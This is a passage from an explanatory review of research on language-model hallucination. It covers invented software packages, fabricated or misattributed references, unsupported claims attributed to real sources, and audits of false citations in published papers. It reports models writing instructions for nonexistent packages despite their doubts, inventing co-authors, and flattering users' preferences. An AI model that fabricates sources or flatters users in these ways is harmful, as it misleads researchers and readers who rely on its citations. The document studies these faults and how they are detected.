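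The study can't separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the request, because each request appeared in only one wording. Dasu and colleagues write that phrasing the same task as routine work raises hallucination by 21 points, but the documentation requests may have been harder. The order of the wordings stayed the same after they allowed for differences between the 24 subcategories of request, but requests also differ within a subcategory. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, more than twice as much as differences between models.

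The request for dotenv-vault-lite always said the user was on a deadline, so nobody knows how the models would have answered without one. The deadline probably made little difference, since 10 of the 12 requests for nonexistent npm packages each fooled at least 16 models, and the researchers had assigned the wordings more or less at random.

The largest models hallucinated on only 32% of the theoretical impossibilities, compared with 85% of the nonexistent npm and Rust packages. A general tendency to please users should produce similar rates for both. Evidently these models did contradict users when they recognised the problem. A well-known theorem appears in many textbooks, but a model has to infer from the lack of any mention that nobody has published a package called dotenv-vault-lite. This fits the statistical explanation, because it is largely arbitrary which plausible names developers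 have used.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain why a model writes instructions instead of saying that it can't confirm the package exists. Raters could have encouraged this, but so could test scoring. As Dasu and colleagues point out, the usual coding benchmarks contain only tasks with a solution, so refusing never raises a model's score. A better experiment would give every request, in all ten wordings, to both a base model and its post-trained version. If the base model supplied instructions just as often, training on approval wouldn't be needed to explain them. If only the post-trained version supplied them more often when the wording applied pressure, that would support the explanation that models are trained to satisfy users.

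The answers that included a warning are the best evidence here that models sometimes comply despite doubts, because the answers state those doubts. Warnings appeared in 29% of the hallucinations from the three most reliable models but in only 4% of those from the two oldest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and only later learn to act on it, though a comparison of 17 models can't establish that order. They propose that coding tools ask a model whether a request is feasible before asking for code, or withhold code when the model has expressed doubt. Withholding code would not stop the two thirds of hallucinations in which the model gave complete code without a warning.

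## Invented references and unsupported technical claims

A report that cites a nonexistent paper looks like any other report, so readers discover the error only if they look for the paper. Even if the paper exists, it may not support the claim, and checking that requires reading it. Invented software packages are easier to catch because a program that tries to import one stops with an error message.

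In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models for both invented references and unsupported technical claims. Their test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, half of them cited more than 1,000 times and half cited 5 to 30 times. The medical questions come from published guidelines. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation contains three answers. Except on programming questions, the tested model is told to cite a source for each factual claim.

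### Checking a claim against its source

The researchers check answers on law, research and medicine one claim at a time:

1. A language model picks out statements that come with a source, skipping any expressions of uncertainty.
2. A program searches the web for each source, in up to five rounds, and opens the full text where it can, including PDFs.
3. It keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
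4. A judge model decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.

A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. In one of the paper's examples, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists and is cited correctly, but it stresses that the answers should not change over time.

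The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail, so declining to answer does not change a model's rate. The researchers took up to five claims from each answer in 100 conversations per subject, or at most 1,500 claims for each model and subject.

Under these strict checks, a claim fails if its source supports only part of it, and a legal citation fails if the year or page number is wrong. A failed claim can therefore be true. But citing a source implies that the source supports the claim, and that implication is false even if the claim is true.

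Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers by hand, which took about ten hours. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source existed and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support, so some of these are hard for people too.

### What web search fixed

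The table shows the results for the research questions as shares of all checked claims. The third column is the last column minus the first.

| Model | Source doesn't exist as cited | Claim fails the support check | Source is real but doesn't support the claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
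| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Web search removed most of the invented sources but was less effective against unsupported claims. The second column overcounts these claims because it also includes nearly all the invented sources. The judge was instructed to fail a claim on the support check if its source doesn't exist.

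The third column leaves those out and shows a large difference between the two models. Search halved the share of Opus's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them, but GPT-5.2's share hardly changed. Among only the claims that cited a real source, the unsupported share fell from 74% to 24% for Opus and from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2.

Fan and colleagues offer a practical reason. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, although the judge could. A model might find the right paper and then have to supply its details from memory or from a short summary. Claude also cited more encyclopaedia pages than GPT, which more often cited research papers. Claude's better result may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, and those sources wouldn't suit a user who wanted the original research.

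### The February 2026 ranking

The next table shows selected results from the paper's ranking. The unit counted is a claim in the first three subjects but a whole answer in programming, so the average combines two measures.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
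| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

Search didn't help everywhere, and it made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law and Opus slightly worse at programming. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. On law, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, but Opus's rate stayed at about 45% from its medium to its highest setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote more detailed answers with more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

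All these models came out between August and December 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to the flagships of late 2026. HalluHard's rates are also far higher than those in ordinary use. On LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% even without search. HalluHard's rates are higher because its topics are more obscure and each claim must have a source that fully supports it.

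### Why programming errors fell as conversations went on

For programming, a judge model with web search looks for three faults: commands that install nonexistent packages, imports that don't exist, and calls that use nonexistent functions or invented arguments. One fault is enough to count the entire answer as hallucinated. The judge reads the whole answer because an answer can define its own functions, and searching the web for each function separately would wrongly flag these as invented. Ordinary logic errors don't count, as in the narrower definitions of code hallucination. Invented function calls were the most common fault.

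Programming answers became more reliable over the three turns, while answers on law, research and medicine became less reliable. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the conversations becoming narrower. A user might first ask for five Scala libraries that do a specialised job, then ask the model to fix one function. The second task gives the model fewer chances to name something that doesn't exist.

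A suggested explanation for the other subjects is that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first answers (20%), while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Such copying is too rare in Opus to explain much by itself, but an early mistake could also mislead a model in less visible ways.

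The follow-up questions may be harder. The researchers told the model playing the user to be specific, and a more specific question about case law requires more obscure facts. To separate this effect from that of a wrong first answer, they could have replaced the first answer with a correct one and asked the same follow-up.

### Guessing about things a model half knows

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about invented things and some about real but obscure ones. For example, they asked for the dimensions of a painting by an artist shown in a local gallery, and which gallery represents an artwork that doesn't exist. In questions about art and research papers, they used the same wording for real and invented items.

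Models guessed more often about the obscure items and declined more often on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains a few traces of an obscure painting, enough to make a guess worthwhile, but none of an invented one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy, a familiar name, fits this idea.

However, models don't always decline when asked about invented things. They wrote instructions for dotenv-vault-lite, a package that doesn't exist. Its name combines familiar parts, so it may seem half known too. The request also asked for working code, whereas the question about the artwork asked directly for a fact.

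### Why the newest models rarely invent references

Obscure facts remain a problem, but other evidence suggests that some recent models now rarely invent references. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. One was from Walters and Wilder (2023), who asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and searched for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, but some other models still did.

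They tested 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they repeated the original experiment, fitted a trend over the models' release dates and calculated how much of the original effect remained by September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the effect remained. If the effect is the share of fake citations, a rate of up to 11% would count as expired, so an expired fault may still occur. The label describes the trend across models, and an individual model can still show the full effect.

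By this measure 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Three of the verdicts bear on hallucination and approval:

- **Sycophancy:** six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to drop a correct answer when a user objects. But the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers had become stronger.
- **Package names:** models still invented them, but less than before.
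- **Obscure subjects:** hallucination here had also weakened without expiring.

The sycophancy results suggest that pressure now changes models' factual answers less, but their praise depends more on what users like. This agrees with the tests in which recent models flattered people mainly on questions with no fixed answer.

The retest appeared on 2 November 2026 as an interactive web page. In a blog post about it, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the best models invent no citations or almost none. The retest has not been peer reviewed, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. The original prompts had also been public for years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones.

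### Why another test still found one in three

In September 2026, a different test produced a much worse result. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked models to supply it in full, with its title, authors, journal, year and an identifying number. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four large databases, including PubMed and Google Scholar.

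Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the 24,518 responses were fabricated. This is close to the 55% from 2023 only by coincidence, since the average covers models released from 2023 to 2026. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

A model writing a literature review can choose what to cite, so it can keep to famous papers it can recall accurately and omit uncertain references without anyone noticing. In the biomedical test, the model had to complete one particular reference or openly refuse. There may also have been no suitable reference to supply, because 50 of the 69 missing references were themselves fabrications that had appeared in print. However, adjusting for the mix of passages didn't change the study's conclusions.

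The newest model in the biomedical study came out in May 2026, before GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Fabrication rates also varied widely around the 35.3% average. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in more than 75% of responses, so each fabricated less than a quarter. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated 10.2%. The other two models from 2026 must therefore have done much worse for the average to be that high.

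Opus 4.8 achieved its low rate partly by declining to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3% of the time. Of the references Opus 4.8 did give, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that hardly ever declined. Whether Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.5 did better depends on how much harm an invented reference does compared with a refusal, as with the penalties on AA-Omniscience.

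None of the 26 models could search the web. In HalluHard, search cut Opus 4.5's invented sources by more than 80%, so if the models in Queen and Zou's retest could search, that alone could explain much of the difference.

Together, the results are consistent with recent models seldom inventing references when they can choose their sources or look them up, but often doing so when they have to produce a particular one from memory. Testing the same models on both tasks, with and without search, would show how much the type of task and access to search each contribute.

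### Real papers with invented authors

A model can also cite a real paper but get its authors wrong. In the biomedical study, 30.9% of responses gave a real title and an identifier that led to the right paper. Almost all of these had the correct journal and year, but only about half had the correct authors. When the authors were wrong, the first was usually right and the model had invented the others.

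| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Correct authors, out of those papers | Correct in every detail, out of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

These three models would score about equally on a test that only checks whether a paper exists. But Sonnet 4.5 gave a fully correct reference much less often than the other two, and a reader who finds the paper by its title might not check the author list.

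Some other responses paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. One model named a study of fat tissue around the heart but gave the identifier of an article on orthodontics.

### Is approval needed to explain it?

The biomedical results are consistent with Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that a model may invent references because it is too small to store every title. For every developer that supplied models of different sizes, the smallest gave the fewest real papers with working identifiers. The rate was 0.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and 12.9% for the one with 235 billion, while Ministral 3B never gave one. The invented co-authors may have a similar cause, since other papers often shorten every name after the first to "et al."

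When models fabricated a reference for one of the 50 gaps where a fabricated reference had been, they almost never reproduced the original. They seem to invent such references afresh, so copying from papers that already contain fabricated references is unlikely to be the main cause, at least so far. Invented package names are different, because models from different companies often produce the same one.

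Lack of knowledge doesn't explain why a model gives a reference instead of declining. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 come from the same developer, yet one refused about half the requests and the other almost none, so developers can change how willing a model is to answer. The study doesn't identify the reason for the difference, so training on approval and test scoring both remain possible causes.

Training for approval might explain unsupported claims about real sources better than it explains invented references. Raters can look up a title far more quickly than they can check what the paper says, so training on their ratings would discourage invented papers more strongly than misused ones. The results match this prediction, but Fan and colleagues have a simpler explanation. Titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text, so models learn the details less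 well. Neither study compared models before and after training on human preferences, so neither shows how much approval contributes.

### Why more invented references reach print

The number of false references in published papers has risen while the best models have improved. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports on an audit published in *The Lancet*, also led by Topaz. His team checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers and flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. The rate rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers through 2023 to 51.3 by the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

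A model's error rate is only one of the things that determine such a count. Roughly,

false references in print = R · u · f · (1 − d),

where R is the number of references published, u is the share that authors take from a model, f is the share of those that are invented, and d is the share of invented ones that somebody catches before publication.

Suppose authors publish a million references, take 1% of them from a model that invents half of the references it gives, and catch 90% of the inventions. Then 500 invented references reach print. If authors later take 20% of a million references from a better model that invents a tenth, and still catch 90% of the inventions, 2,000 reach print. That is four times as many, although the better model invents references at a fifth of the rate. If authors come to trust the better model and catch only 80%, the number doubles to 4,000.

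These figures are invented, but evidence suggests that use of models has grown and that many authors don't check. Topaz told *Nature* that the increase probably comes from wider use of language models, including older ones. An author who uses an old or free model gets that model's error rate, however well the latest one does. Even careful people can miss a false reference. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), a Chinese interview with Topaz, describes how one nearly fooled him.

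The *Lancet* audit ends in February 2026, before the newest models in Queen and Zou's retest came out that September. Printed errors could still start to fall once authors have switched to them.

### A much larger estimate

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review) and from PubMed Central, a library of journal articles.

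They didn't decide which individual references were false. Some real references have always been hard to match to a database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how common unmatched titles were before chatbots and treated any later increase as hallucination. If 1% of titles had no match in 2022 and 1.3% had none in 2025, for example, the estimate would be 0.3%. In August 2025 the actual increases were:

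| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated invented references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% |

The annual total assumes that the trend up to August continued to December and that nothing else made titles harder to match after 2022. Zhao and colleagues consider the figure conservative because their method counts a reference as real if its title exists, even if its other details are wrong.

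The two audits' estimates differ widely even for the same library, PubMed Central. The *Lancet* rate works out at roughly 0.013% of references at the end of 2025, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for that August. The *Lancet* team had to identify each false reference, and Topaz and colleagues describe the flagged ones as having identifiers that led to unrelated papers, so the team may have missed invented references without identifiers. Its count is best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as an estimate that depends on its baseline.

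Smaller audits also found increases. One in the journal *PNAS* found more than 1,100 suspected false references in half a million articles, with the rate rising up to March 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln*. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified cases at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

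### Who cites them and who catches them

The false references are spread thinly over many papers. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with a small share of unmatched references increased much faster than papers full of them. This suggests that many authors accept a few bad suggestions among good ones. Some papers contain many false references, such as a urology paper with 18 fabricated references out of 30. The *Lancet* team also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, which could account for some of the increase.

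Several patterns connect the increase to language models. Papers whose wording suggested more use of a model had more unmatched references, and so did fields where such wording was common. The correlation across arXiv fields was 0.44, which is moderate and doesn't prove that models caused the errors. Authors with few earlier publications were also more likely to cite missing papers. They may use models more, but they also know the literature less well and so are less likely to notice a false title.

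Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, well after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. To explain the lag, the *Lancet* team points to the 100 to 200 days papers usually spend between submission and publication, but preprints skip most of that delay and show the same timing. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that when chatbots gained search and research features, people began using them to find sources, not just to improve their prose. If so, search may have led to more invented references in print by encouraging people to take references from models, even though it makes each reference a model gives more reliable.

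Existing checks catch only some of the errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the published versions. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Once published, a false reference can appear in Google Scholar as its own entry, which makes later checks less reliable.

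Some of these errors should be easy to fix, because a program can look up a title just as it can a package name. Many publishers now use software that does this, and arXiv has threatened a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked model output. Aaron Tay, a data services librarian, tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus and found that the tools almost never invent a source. They retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation.

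Those tools still sometimes cite real papers for claims the papers don't support. Neither the *Lancet* audit nor the larger one could count such cases, since both looked only for cited works that couldn't be found. Zhao and colleagues believe these cases are more common than invented references, and no database lookup will find them.
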